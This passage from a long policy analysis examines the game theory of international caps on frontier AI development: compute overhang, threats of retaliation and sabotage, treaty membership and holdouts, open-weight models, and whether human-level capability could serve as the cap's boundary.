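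Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), tests whether a fast restart is harmful. It distinguishes the monthly risk posed by an existing powerful system from the risk added by each step to a stronger one. To isolate the effect of overhang, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A developer that pauses for 12 months at the start and then resumes with more chips spends less time at the most dangerous levels, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent. If the pause starts after month 12.8 of an 18-month run, the existing system is so dangerous that waiting adds more risk than the faster restart removes.

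This favourable result depends on the assumption that a given step in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about overhang usually think a sudden step is worse because nobody has time to understand the new system. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

A dangerous restart would also change the payoffs during the cap. In Gan's game, if overhang pushed the risk of a two-sided race above about 53 percent, a compliant country would be unwilling to respond to a breach. Safety research during the pause would lower that risk, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

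### Removing the overhang

The most direct remedy is to limit chips as well as capability. Some readers of *Against argument from overhang risk* preferred pausing the most advanced chip factories to pausing training runs. One argued that a five-year delay in opening a large factory would take longer to make up than the same delay in software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use controls on chips, data centres and supply chains to stop training runs above agreed thresholds. The supply-chain controls could also slow growth in the number of chips.

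Reducing the existing stock of chips would reverse some of the past growth in computing power. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so removing half of the chips undoes six months of growth. If both countries did this at month 18, the follower's window would return from 7.1 to 8.6 months. The AI Futures Project proposes a more drastic version, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both countries would lose their chips if the agreement collapsed. Neither could then count on its accumulated stock in a race, which would lower the reward for a breach, provided that a country preparing one could not hide or protect its chips first.

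Countries could also keep their chips but refit them so that they can only run existing models, and the AI Futures Project's scenario relies on this. The chips would still earn income from customers but could not be used for training. Running a model can also produce training data for the next one, however, so the AI Futures Project recommends that companies under a US slowdown agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by AI.

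Restrictions on research are meant to slow progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues included them in their draft agreement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pairs a ban on large training runs with limits on research, though the speaker concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The AI Futures Project suggests publishing research instead, because a company that must share its discoveries with every competitor has little reason to spend money on them. But publication would also help rivals learn from each other faster, and in Gan's model faster learning shortens the time a follower needs to catch up.

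If the parties can't remove the overhang, they have to decide in advance how the cap will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it unresolved which conditions should determine when limits are relaxed. Gan's model constrains the choice, because a condition such as "until safety researchers are ready" may take longer to meet than the cap can last. The parties would then need either a planned restart before the cap fails or enough control over chips to keep it in place.

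## Retaliation: which threats are credible against a breach

A party that discovers a breach in time can resume its own development, cut off the rival's chips or trade, sabotage the rival's projects, or attack them openly. Each response harms the party that uses it. A rival will ignore a threat if it expects that harm to deter the other side from carrying it out.

| Response | Cost to the party using it | Speed | Effect on the rival's lead |
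|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Spending, and the danger of a two-sided race | Weeks or months to restart | Can prevent or limit a lead if it starts in time |
| Cutting off chips or trade | Lost sales and counter-sanctions | Slow, because the rival keeps the chips it has | Slows further progress |
| Sabotage | Discovery, counter-sabotage, escalation | Fast if prepared in advance | Delays a project but leaves the knowledge behind it |
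| Open attack | War, possibly nuclear | Hours or days | Destroys hardware but not copied models or know-how |

### Resuming development

Grim trigger and Gan's game rely on the threat to resume development, which is credible when P exceeds S. In Gan's example, a country that restarts regains strategic control worth 1.2 and takes on extra cost and risk worth 0.8. The threat stays credible unless the value of control, set at 4 in the example, falls below about 2.67. Monitoring costs don't affect the choice because the country has already paid them.

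The threat also fails for a country that expects less than a third of the control in a race. With a 30 percent share, restarting is worth 0.52 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the country would tolerate a breach. Its stronger rival would only slightly prefer compliance. If control were worth 4.3 instead of 4, the stronger country would gain by breaching, and the weaker one still would not race in response.

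### When a race is too dangerous to resume

Gan's simulation gives an 80 percent risk of catastrophe for a race that starts on the first day of the pause. At that risk, P is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while S is at least zero, even if a lone breach is just as dangerous as a race. The compliant country does better to keep waiting than to race. Its rival knows this, so monitoring cannot deter a breach.

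If a lone breach is as dangerous as a race, the threat to retaliate becomes credible once that risk falls below 70 percent. In the simulation, safety research takes about six months to make a race safe enough, and until then the cap would need some other support.

A careful restart might be more credible than an all-out one. At full speed, the leader in Gan's simulation puts half of its computing power into capability research. It could stay ahead of a racing follower with only 0.85 percent, because the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace when both have reached the same capability. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on how the leader uses the rest:

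| Leader's policy while the follower races | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| 0.85% of computing power for capability research | 72% |
| 2.5% for capability research | 57% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety research | 41% |
| Slowing whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The 41 percent option would make the threat credible if the leader kept half of the control and a lone breach carried a 20 percent risk. Restarting would then recover control worth 1.18, against extra cost and risk worth 0.81. Gan does not make this connection, and his figures describe a leader that adopts the policy from the start, not one that restarts mid-pause. The monthly ceiling does worst because it slows the leader late, when its systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. If two countries were evenly matched, neither would have a lead that let it go slowly.

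### Cutting off chips and trade

Export restrictions would do little to stop a breakout already under way. Gan estimates how much longer the follower would need to catch up with a halted leader under three restrictions.

| Restriction on the follower | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Speed of its own research cut by 25 percent | 13.5 |
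| Learning from the leader halved | 14.9 |

The first two restrictions roughly represent limits on hardware, and the third represents better protection of algorithms. Gan applies them from the start and ignores their cost. They would have less time to work if they were imposed after a breach. Halving the growth of research capacity adds only 1.3 months because the follower can still use the chips it already has.

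Trade sanctions can still strengthen deterrence by making a breach more expensive. Suppose the compliant country restarts after a timely finding and also imposes sanctions that cost the rival F. The chance of timely detection then needs to be only

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P + F).

With Gan's payoffs and F = 1, the minimum falls from 32 to 22 percent. At his monitoring cost, the shortest response window that can support the cap falls from 6.89 to about 4.4 months.

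Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. Once the race has restarted, a government gains little from a general trade ban unless the ban slows its rival, so it may decide to keep trading. Cutting off chips is easier to justify because it serves the government's own interest in the race. A government that already restricts chip sales has less left to threaten, although it could offer to relax the restrictions as a reward for compliance.

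### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that finds the race too dangerous to rejoin could instead sabotage its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is so easy that the leading AI powers already deter each other this way, even without an agreement.

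Sabotage may be a milder punishment than a race. If it restores the cap and the rival loses only what it spent on the secret project (0.6 in Gan's example), the rival ends up with 1.9, compared with 1.0 from a race. To deter a breach, sabotage must therefore succeed at least 54 percent of the time, while the threat to restart the race needs only a 32 percent chance of detecting the breach in time.

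Critics have questioned whether the threat of sabotage is clear, practical and credible. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) examines the comparison with nuclear deterrence. That comparison is imperfect because nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage responds to a project whose aims and progress outsiders have to estimate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that such ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely. She suggests that faster development could even improve stability by reducing the ambiguity.

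Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this objection by proposing that states spell out the steps of escalation and use inspections to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones. A cap would also help by giving both sides an agreed line, though they could still dispute whether a particular system had crossed it.

Another objection is that the targets may be hard to reach. The MAIM proposal assumes that the largest data centres are difficult to protect because they are fixed, easy to spot and dependent on power and cooling. Putting them underground would add years to construction and still leave them exposed to insiders and hackers. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states harden their projects against quieter sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which makes deterrence unstable. A state could also spread its work across many sites, or use better algorithms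 to do it with fewer chips.

Inspections can make sabotage easier. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can also threaten a state's security. A list of data centres that helps inspectors count chips also shows an attacker where to strike. A state that expects sabotage may therefore refuse the monitoring that a cap needs. Gan's monitoring cost does not include this danger.

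Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not consider the threat of sabotage credible short of nuclear weapons, and instead proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience. Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, expects states to remain vulnerable to nuclear attack. If he is right, attacking a nuclear power would still be very dangerous, but an AI lead would also be less decisive.

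A small risk of war can be enough to make sabotage unattractive. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of restoring the cap, worth 2.5 to the compliant country, and otherwise leaves that country with S = 0.6. The average without war is 1.55. If war is worth −10, sabotage is better than restarting the race, worth 1.0, only if the chance of war is below 4.8 percent. If the country would not restart the race anyway, sabotage is better than waiting as long as that chance is below 8.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Quieter forms of sabotage should carry less risk than missiles. But covert action may be a weak deterrent, because a rival that doesn't know why its project failed may try again.

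Even successful sabotage only delays the rival. It keeps its researchers and their knowledge, may have copies of its models elsewhere, and can rebuild with better protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that new technology can make deterrence temporary.

### When both sides sabotage from the start

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, June 2026) models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other, even though neither has breached an agreement.

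If a country's best choice is to sabotage its rival even when the rival complies, the threat of sabotage can't protect a cap, because complying doesn't spare the rival. To deter a breach, a party must be willing to carry out its threat after a breach and to hold back as long as the rival complies. MAIM depends on both conditions equally.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the grim-trigger models, by contrast, repeated play can make restraint worthwhile. The difference may arise because damage and technological leads carry over from round to round, whereas each round of the simplest repeated games starts afresh.

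Root's last extension adds risks that accumulate as development continues, including misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

### Keeping the weaker party able to race

A country that is behind (the laggard) may lose its threat to race if it stops developing while the leader continues. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain that avoids this, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states that have renounced nuclear weapons to use civilian nuclear technology. In the model, the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the bargain needs no outside enforcer.

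When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100, and the leader is certain to win under the bargain. The leader shares discoveries worth 20 to the laggard and loses 20 in advantage by doing so. Without the bargain, both race, and the laggard wins with probability w. Racing also gives the laggard a net 5 from ordinary discoveries, while the leader loses 10 through competition and accidents.

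The laggard accepts if 20 ≥ 100w + 5, where w is its chance of winning, so it would rather race if w is above 15 percent. The leader shares if 80 ≥ 100(1 − w) − 10, so it would rather keep its discoveries if w is below 10 percent. Between 10 and 15 percent, both prefer the bargain. If the laggard's research harmed the leader by 20 or more, for example because accidents spread across borders, the leader would share however far behind the laggard was.

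Paying a laggard to stay out of the race is less reliable than sharing technology with it, because money does not preserve the laggard's position. Suppose the leader pays a laggard that has a 12 percent chance of winning. As the leader continues its research, that chance falls below 10 percent and the leader no longer has a reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money while it can still race. Shared discoveries can keep the gap roughly constant, so the laggard's threat to race remains credible.

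Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain does not require perfect monitoring by either party. Secret research is less attractive to a laggard that receives many of the leader's discoveries anyway.

The leader keeps pursuing the technology that the laggard gives up, so this is not a mutual cap. The same method could help the weaker party in a mutual cap, but technical help would also let that party break out faster in secret.

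### The temptation to forgive

Even if P exceeds S, the parties may do better after a breach by renegotiating and returning to the cap than by racing. In Gan's example, returning to the cap gives each of them 2.5 instead of 1.0. But a rival that expects this has less to lose from breaching. Gan excludes the problem by assuming that a country that starts a secret advance cannot stop it, and that nobody can move after a successful breakout.

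Let f be the probability that the parties forgive a breach found in time and restore the cap on its old terms. The chance of timely detection must then be at least

q ≥ (T − R) / [T − P − f(R − P)].

| Chance of forgiveness | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

If there is a 50% chance of forgiveness, the shortest window that can support Gan's cap rises from 6.89 months to 11.9, almost the full 12 months available on the first day. If forgiveness is certain, no realistic monitoring is enough to support the cap.

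The parties could still avoid a race if the breaching party had to pay to restore the cap. A payment of 1.5 would leave it with 1.0, the same as racing, and so deter a breach just as well. The injured party would receive 4.0 and have good reason to accept, while the breaching party would be indifferent between paying and racing. If the two bargained from equal strength after the breach, they might instead split the gains from avoiding a race equally and return to 2.5 each, which would fully forgive the breach. Agreeing on the penalty in advance could help by giving them an obvious settlement. The penalty could be chips or wider inspection rights instead of money, though giving up chips would also reduce the breaching party's ability to race if it later refused the remaining terms.

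An automatic response would leave less room for renegotiation. The AI Futures Project's plan, in which both countries lose their chips if an agreement collapses, could work this way if neither government could stop the process. But then they couldn't stop it after a false alarm either.

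## More than two actors: holdouts and open-weight models

When only two parties keep a cap and one breaks it, the other knows who did it and decides alone how to respond. In a larger group, each member has a smaller share of the benefit to protect, more members could cheat, and each may leave the response to the others. Some actors may never join.

### The arithmetic of larger groups

Economists often use a cartel to show why numbers matter. Suppose n equal firms share a market worth 1 per period, so each earns 1/n while all of them keep the agreed price. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and then a price war cuts everyone's profit to zero. T is therefore 1, R is 1/n and P is 0, and the grim-trigger condition becomes

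δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The third column below applies Fearon's condition for slow detection to the same cartel, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year. In the last column, each member is assumed to have an independent 5 percent chance of breaching.

| Members | Discount factor needed | Longest detection lag | Chance that nobody breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.9 years | 90% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.1 years | 86% |
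| 5 | 0.80 | 2.2 years | 77% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 years | 60% |

For ten members to have a 90 percent chance of no breach, each can have at most about a 1 percent chance of breaching. False alarms add up in the same way. If inspectors wrongly accuse each member in 5 percent of periods, they will accuse at least one of ten compliant members in about 40 percent of periods.

The comparison with a cartel probably overstates the problem for AI, because members of a cap divide only some of its benefits. Each gets the full benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe, and in Gan's example they divide only strategic control. If three equal countries each expect a third of that control and the risks stay the same, R falls from 2.5 to 1.9 and P from 1.0 to 0.6, while T stays at 3.2. The chance of timely detection needed to deter a breach therefore rises from 32 to 50 percent. The threat to race is also weaker,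 since the two injured countries would each get 0.6 whether both restarted or both let the breach stand.

Governments can reduce the number of parties by taking responsibility for their own companies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each state to prevent forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction. The United States and China would then be two parties, no matter how many developers they have.

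### Treaties that countries can refuse to join

The cartel calculation assumes that everyone has already joined. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would join a treaty that no third party can enforce. He found that such a treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

The countries in his model are identical. Each benefits from every country's pollution cuts but pays only for its own. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, each outsider chooses what is best for itself, and any member can leave.

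A simple example shows why treaty membership stays small. Suppose each of ten countries gains 1 from every unit of cuts, whichever country makes it, and making q units of cuts costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a treaty with k members, each member cuts k units, because each unit is worth k to the members combined.

| Treaty members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
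|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50.0 | – |

If all ten countries join, each gets 50, but a country that leaves gets 81.5 because the other nine still make large cuts. The largest stable treaty has three members. A fourth country would get 14 by joining but 15.5 by staying out. The limit would still be three with a hundred countries.

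Barrett also studied a repeated version in which members cannot rely on a punishment that they would later prefer to call off. The same temptation to forgive weakens a two-party cap. Members of an environmental treaty punish a country by making smaller cuts themselves, which hurts all of them, so a large group has good reason to overlook one defection. In both versions, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource.

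### Penalties for staying out

Members can make staying out less attractive. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and considers trade restrictions as a way to do so.

Suppose that treaty members stop trading with outsiders, and that each side loses 4.5 for every broken trading relationship. If all ten countries in the example have joined, a country that leaves gets 81.5 − 9 × 4.5 = 41, which is less than the 50 it gets by staying, so the full treaty is stable. But the full treaty is hard to reach. If only five countries have joined, a sixth would lose trade with the four remaining outsiders and would rather stay out. Once six have joined, each remaining country does better to join.

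This tipping point gives countries a reason to agree that a treaty will take effect only when enough of them have signed. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice modelled countries that choose this minimum themselves in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*. They found that a binding minimum can sustain a treaty, though only among some of the countries.

The penalty must also be credible. Once a country has decided to stay out for good, each member loses 4.5 by refusing to trade with it and gains nothing in return. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

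An AI cap differs from this model in ways that help and hurt. It needs fewer members, because a country that can't build AI near the cap does no harm by staying out. Cutting off chips is easier to justify than a general trade ban, and it is practical because few companies supply them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them.

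A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves money but doesn't undo the other countries' cuts. One outsider that exceeds an AI cap, however, can undo the safety that all the members achieved by complying, and it may also gain a decisive advantage. It is therefore more tempted to stay out than Barrett's outsiders are, and the members can't safely ignore it.

### More teams and more knowledge

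The number of actors also affects how dangerous the race would be if a cap failed or never started. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

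If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a riskier victory. If every team knows every capability, safety depends on the leader's margin over the second team. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which carries a 70 percent risk of disaster.

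The next table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No knowledge | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two of these patterns have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams lowers the risk. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. But it is always at least as safe for them to know no capabilities at all.

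This finding complicates the case for transparency. Caps need monitoring, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model firms gain by revealing internal progress to each other. The results differ because information has different uses in the two models. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so they can use information only to judge how close the contest is. In a repeated game, players can also use it to detect a breach in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

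Inspectors could reveal less about who is ahead by reporting only whether a party has exceeded the cap, not how close each party is to it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires its technical body to give the United States and China, the treaty's two leading members, everything the body learns. That would help each side detect a breach, but both would also know who was ahead if the treaty collapsed.

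### When one reckless developer is enough

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied how behaviour spreads in a population of 100 developers who imitate whoever does best. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of safety, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

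When two developers compete for a large prize that is close, the result depends on that risk. With s = 1.5, developers as a group do better if all are safe whenever the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent, but safe behaviour spreads only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would be better off without it.

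With more teams, this zone grows. The lower limit stays at 33 percent, but extending the same calculation to n teams raises the upper limit to

1 − 1 / [s × n × (1 + ½ + … + 1/n)],

which is 94 percent for five teams and 98 percent for ten. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race. Developers who copy their rival's last move don't prevent this, because the prize is gone before their response matters.

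When the prize is far away, both safe developers and those who copy their rivals do well, and the chance of getting caught matters more than speed. This agrees with the repeated games, in which a cap is easier to keep when decisive AI is distant. The model's welfare measure includes only developers' earnings, so fast, unsafe work counts as desirable whenever the risk of a setback is low, and the model can't show whether the public would agree.

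### How long two leaders can wait

The two leading countries could start a cap without waiting for other countries, but it would then last only until another country caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

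In Gan's example, a cap between the two leaders stops enforcing itself after 18.9 months, so their distrust of each other would end it before a holdout arrived. If monitoring cost half as much, the cap would last 31.8 months and the holdout could arrive first. The cap's duration and the holdout's arrival time are both rough estimates, and the holdout may take longer. A country that is 24 months behind and gets four fifths of its progress by learning from the leaders would need about 48 months to catch up, according to Gan's formula. A growing stock of chips would shorten that time.

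When a holdout gets close to the cap, the leaders can stay ahead by raising it together. But the holdout's progress then determines how fast the leaders develop, and each leader must trust the other to go no further than the new cap.

The leaders can also offer the holdout something in return for joining, but the longer they wait, the more they will have to offer. In Gan's example, the cap is worth 1.5 more to each leader than a race, so a holdout able to destroy it could demand almost 3 in total. A large payment would also encourage other countries to get close enough to the frontier to demand one. The leaders therefore have reason to bring in likely holdouts early, while those holdouts can do little to threaten the cap.

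The remaining option is coercion, through sanctions, sabotage or force. It works best against weak states. Against a nuclear power, it carries the same danger of war as coercion between the two leaders. Whoever acts bears the burden while everyone under the cap benefits, so each leader would prefer that the other do it.

### A draft treaty's terms for outsiders

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues rewards members and pressures non-members. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto.

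| Subject | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Approval by default, with tracking | Denial by default |
| Buying chip-making equipment | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Denial by default |
| Renting chips located in member countries | Permitted under monitoring | Permitted under monitoring, though members could withdraw access |
| Surveillance | Inspections and intelligence gathering | Intelligence gathering |
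| Forbidden AI work | Dispute procedure, sanctions, force as a last resort | Sanctions, force as a last resort |

Force could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members agree not to treat such actions as aggression, even when they are the target, if the actions are necessary and proportionate. A state that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

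Denying access to new chips is the treaty's version of Barrett's trade penalty. A country that joins can run existing AI models on new hardware, while one that stays out is limited to the chips it already owns or can make or smuggle. The penalty is strongest for countries without a chip industry, which are also the least likely to reach the cap alone. It would be weaker against a country that could build its own supply chain, and it also gives that country a reason to build one.

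The draft also tries to stop a country from joining, collecting chips and then leaving. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It remains subject to force after it leaves. But a government planning a breakout is unlikely to give notice, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that parties could add stronger measures, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

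The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, more than almost any other arms agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has so far lived with those exceptions. A cap on superintelligence might not survive even one, which is why the draft authorizes force so openly. Authorizing force may also make the draft harder to accept. States without a seat on the Executive Council would be asked to accept limits that two governments can change without their consent.

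### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, lets anyone download, run and modify it. The developer can't take the model back, because it doesn't control the copies. If someone publishes a model above the cap, every actor with enough hardware to run it is above the cap too.

The usual threats are poorly suited to preventing the release of an open-weight model above the cap. Detection is easy because everyone sees the release at once, but no response can restore the cap. The motive may also differ from that of a country that breaks out in secret to win sole control. A developer that publishes gives that up, perhaps because it is behind and wants to reduce the leaders' advantage, or because it believes everyone should have access. A thief or a dissatisfied employee could publish a model without caring whether states start racing in response.

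If a cap forbids developers from building stronger models and they comply, they have no model above the cap to release. Under the AI Futures Project's narrower rule, companies may own stronger models but not use them for AI research, so one leaked model could defeat the rule's purpose.

A model that was below the cap when it was released may later exceed it. Scher and colleagues note that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better. A company could withdraw or restrict a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights are published. The draft by Scher and colleagues accepts that people will keep using models already released and bans only modifications that take more than 10²³ operations of further training.

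Small groups could get around that ban more easily than the main limit on training. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. By its estimates, such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban on new training begins. At the same speed, it would reach the limit for modifying an existing model in about ten weeks. A group can therefore do much more with the same hidden hardware if it starts from a published model than if it starts from scratch.

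Releases below the cap also help holdouts. A country that would have spent years reaching the level of a published model can start there and use its chips to close the remaining gap to the cap. The lag between open models and the best closed ones therefore affects how long two leaders can hold a cap alone.

Better algorithms would increase the number of potential holdouts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 H100 chips could do in nine days. A cap that two governments could police at first would then depend on the restraint of thousands of small groups. The draft's limits on research therefore cover methods that would make training much cheaper or allow it outside monitored facilities,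 and members may not publish the results of prohibited research.

The parties could set a lower capability limit for models they publish than for models they develop. The gap would need to be wide enough that outsiders could not close it with further training before the parties noticed and responded. A wider gap gives more protection, but it also leaves outsiders with weaker models and therefore more reason to build their own. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start more modestly, with shared standards for open-weight models on risks such as the development of biological weapons.

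## Human-level capability as a stopping point, and erosion by small steps

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets numerical limits, such as 10²⁴ operations for a training run or 16 chips for an unmonitored cluster. A party can slightly exceed such a limit, and its rival may decide the excess isn't worth a race. The parties could instead place the cap at a boundary people already recognize, such as human-level capability.

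### Why limits settle on conspicuous lines

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how such boundaries work in bargaining and war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he considers two people who must divide $100 without talking to each other. They can succeed if each claims $50. Both might accept other divisions, but each can expect the other to choose half. An outcome like this is a focal point, which parties settle on because it stands out and each expects the other to see it.

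Negotiators who can talk have a similar problem. Each side would usually accept a range of terms rather than have no deal, so each could retreat from almost any position, and the other knows it. A position holds only if neither side expects the other to give it up. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can drop to 50 and hold firm there, but if he drops to 49 the other side will assume he will keep conceding.

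Enemies at war follow the same pattern, although they can hardly negotiate. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. Schelling thinks "no gas" was almost the only rule they could have found, because "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the United States used no nuclear weapons, and a river marked most of the northern border. In Indochina, it sent the French equipment but no troops. Schelling concludes that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, even when another rule would be fairer.

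A limit of "none" is therefore easier to maintain than "no more than this much". It has only one version, so the parties can't disagree about what they agreed to, and the first breach is unmistakable. A party that exceeds a numerical limit has no obvious place to stop, and its rival can't tell a small excess from the beginning of a large one.

Schelling applied this to nuclear weapons, which had become small enough to resemble artillery. Some strategists argued that such weapons deserved no special treatment. He replied that the limit on using them rested on a shared expectation of non-use, and that no limit on size could create the same expectation, because nothing separates one explosive yield from the next. He proposed a test in which people win a prize if they separately write down the same limit on nuclear weapons. He predicted that few people would match on anything more complicated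 than a simple, obvious rule, but he did not claim that the test would prove which limits last.

His argument is strongest for limits that nobody negotiates, because a treaty can set any number and inspectors can report violations. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the START and New START treaties, which limited US and Russian nuclear arsenals by number, held for a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. Under a treaty, a conspicuous line matters more when one party has slightly exceeded the agreed number and the other must decide what the excess means.

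### Human level as a line

Almost everyone is familiar with the idea of a machine as capable as a person, so governments would not have to invent the category. The boundary also matters in practice, because people can still check much of the work of AI systems below it, and a country without such systems can compete using its own scientists and officers. Human supervisors and rivals cannot keep up with systems well above it.

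A cap at human level would still allow large benefits. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI systems as able as top experts cure diseases and bring yearly economic growth of more than 100 percent. These benefits make a cap easier to accept, although in Gan's formulas they barely reduce the temptation to breach it.

A cap at human level is hard to define because AI doesn't reach that level in every skill at once. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that critics call AI "jagged" because it performs some cognitive tasks well but struggles with basic reasoning, long-term planning or acting on its own. Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* that AI has gone from "dumber than a child" to expert level in many domains within a few years. Both descriptions can be true of the same system. A cap that applied once AI surpassed people at any skill would already have applied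 to calculators, which are better than people at arithmetic. If the cap applied only once AI matched people at every skill, AI could first go far beyond them in some, possibly including hacking or weapons design. The parties could average the skills instead, but they would have to bargain over how to weight them.

"Human" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the average person, a trained expert or the best expert alive. Alexander estimates how long AI might take to get from doing 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than one year, 50 percent that it takes less than four, and 75 percent that it takes less than ten. If one government set the cap at the first of these levels and another set it at the second, his odds imply an even chance that they would disagree for at least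 four years about whether AI had reached the cap.

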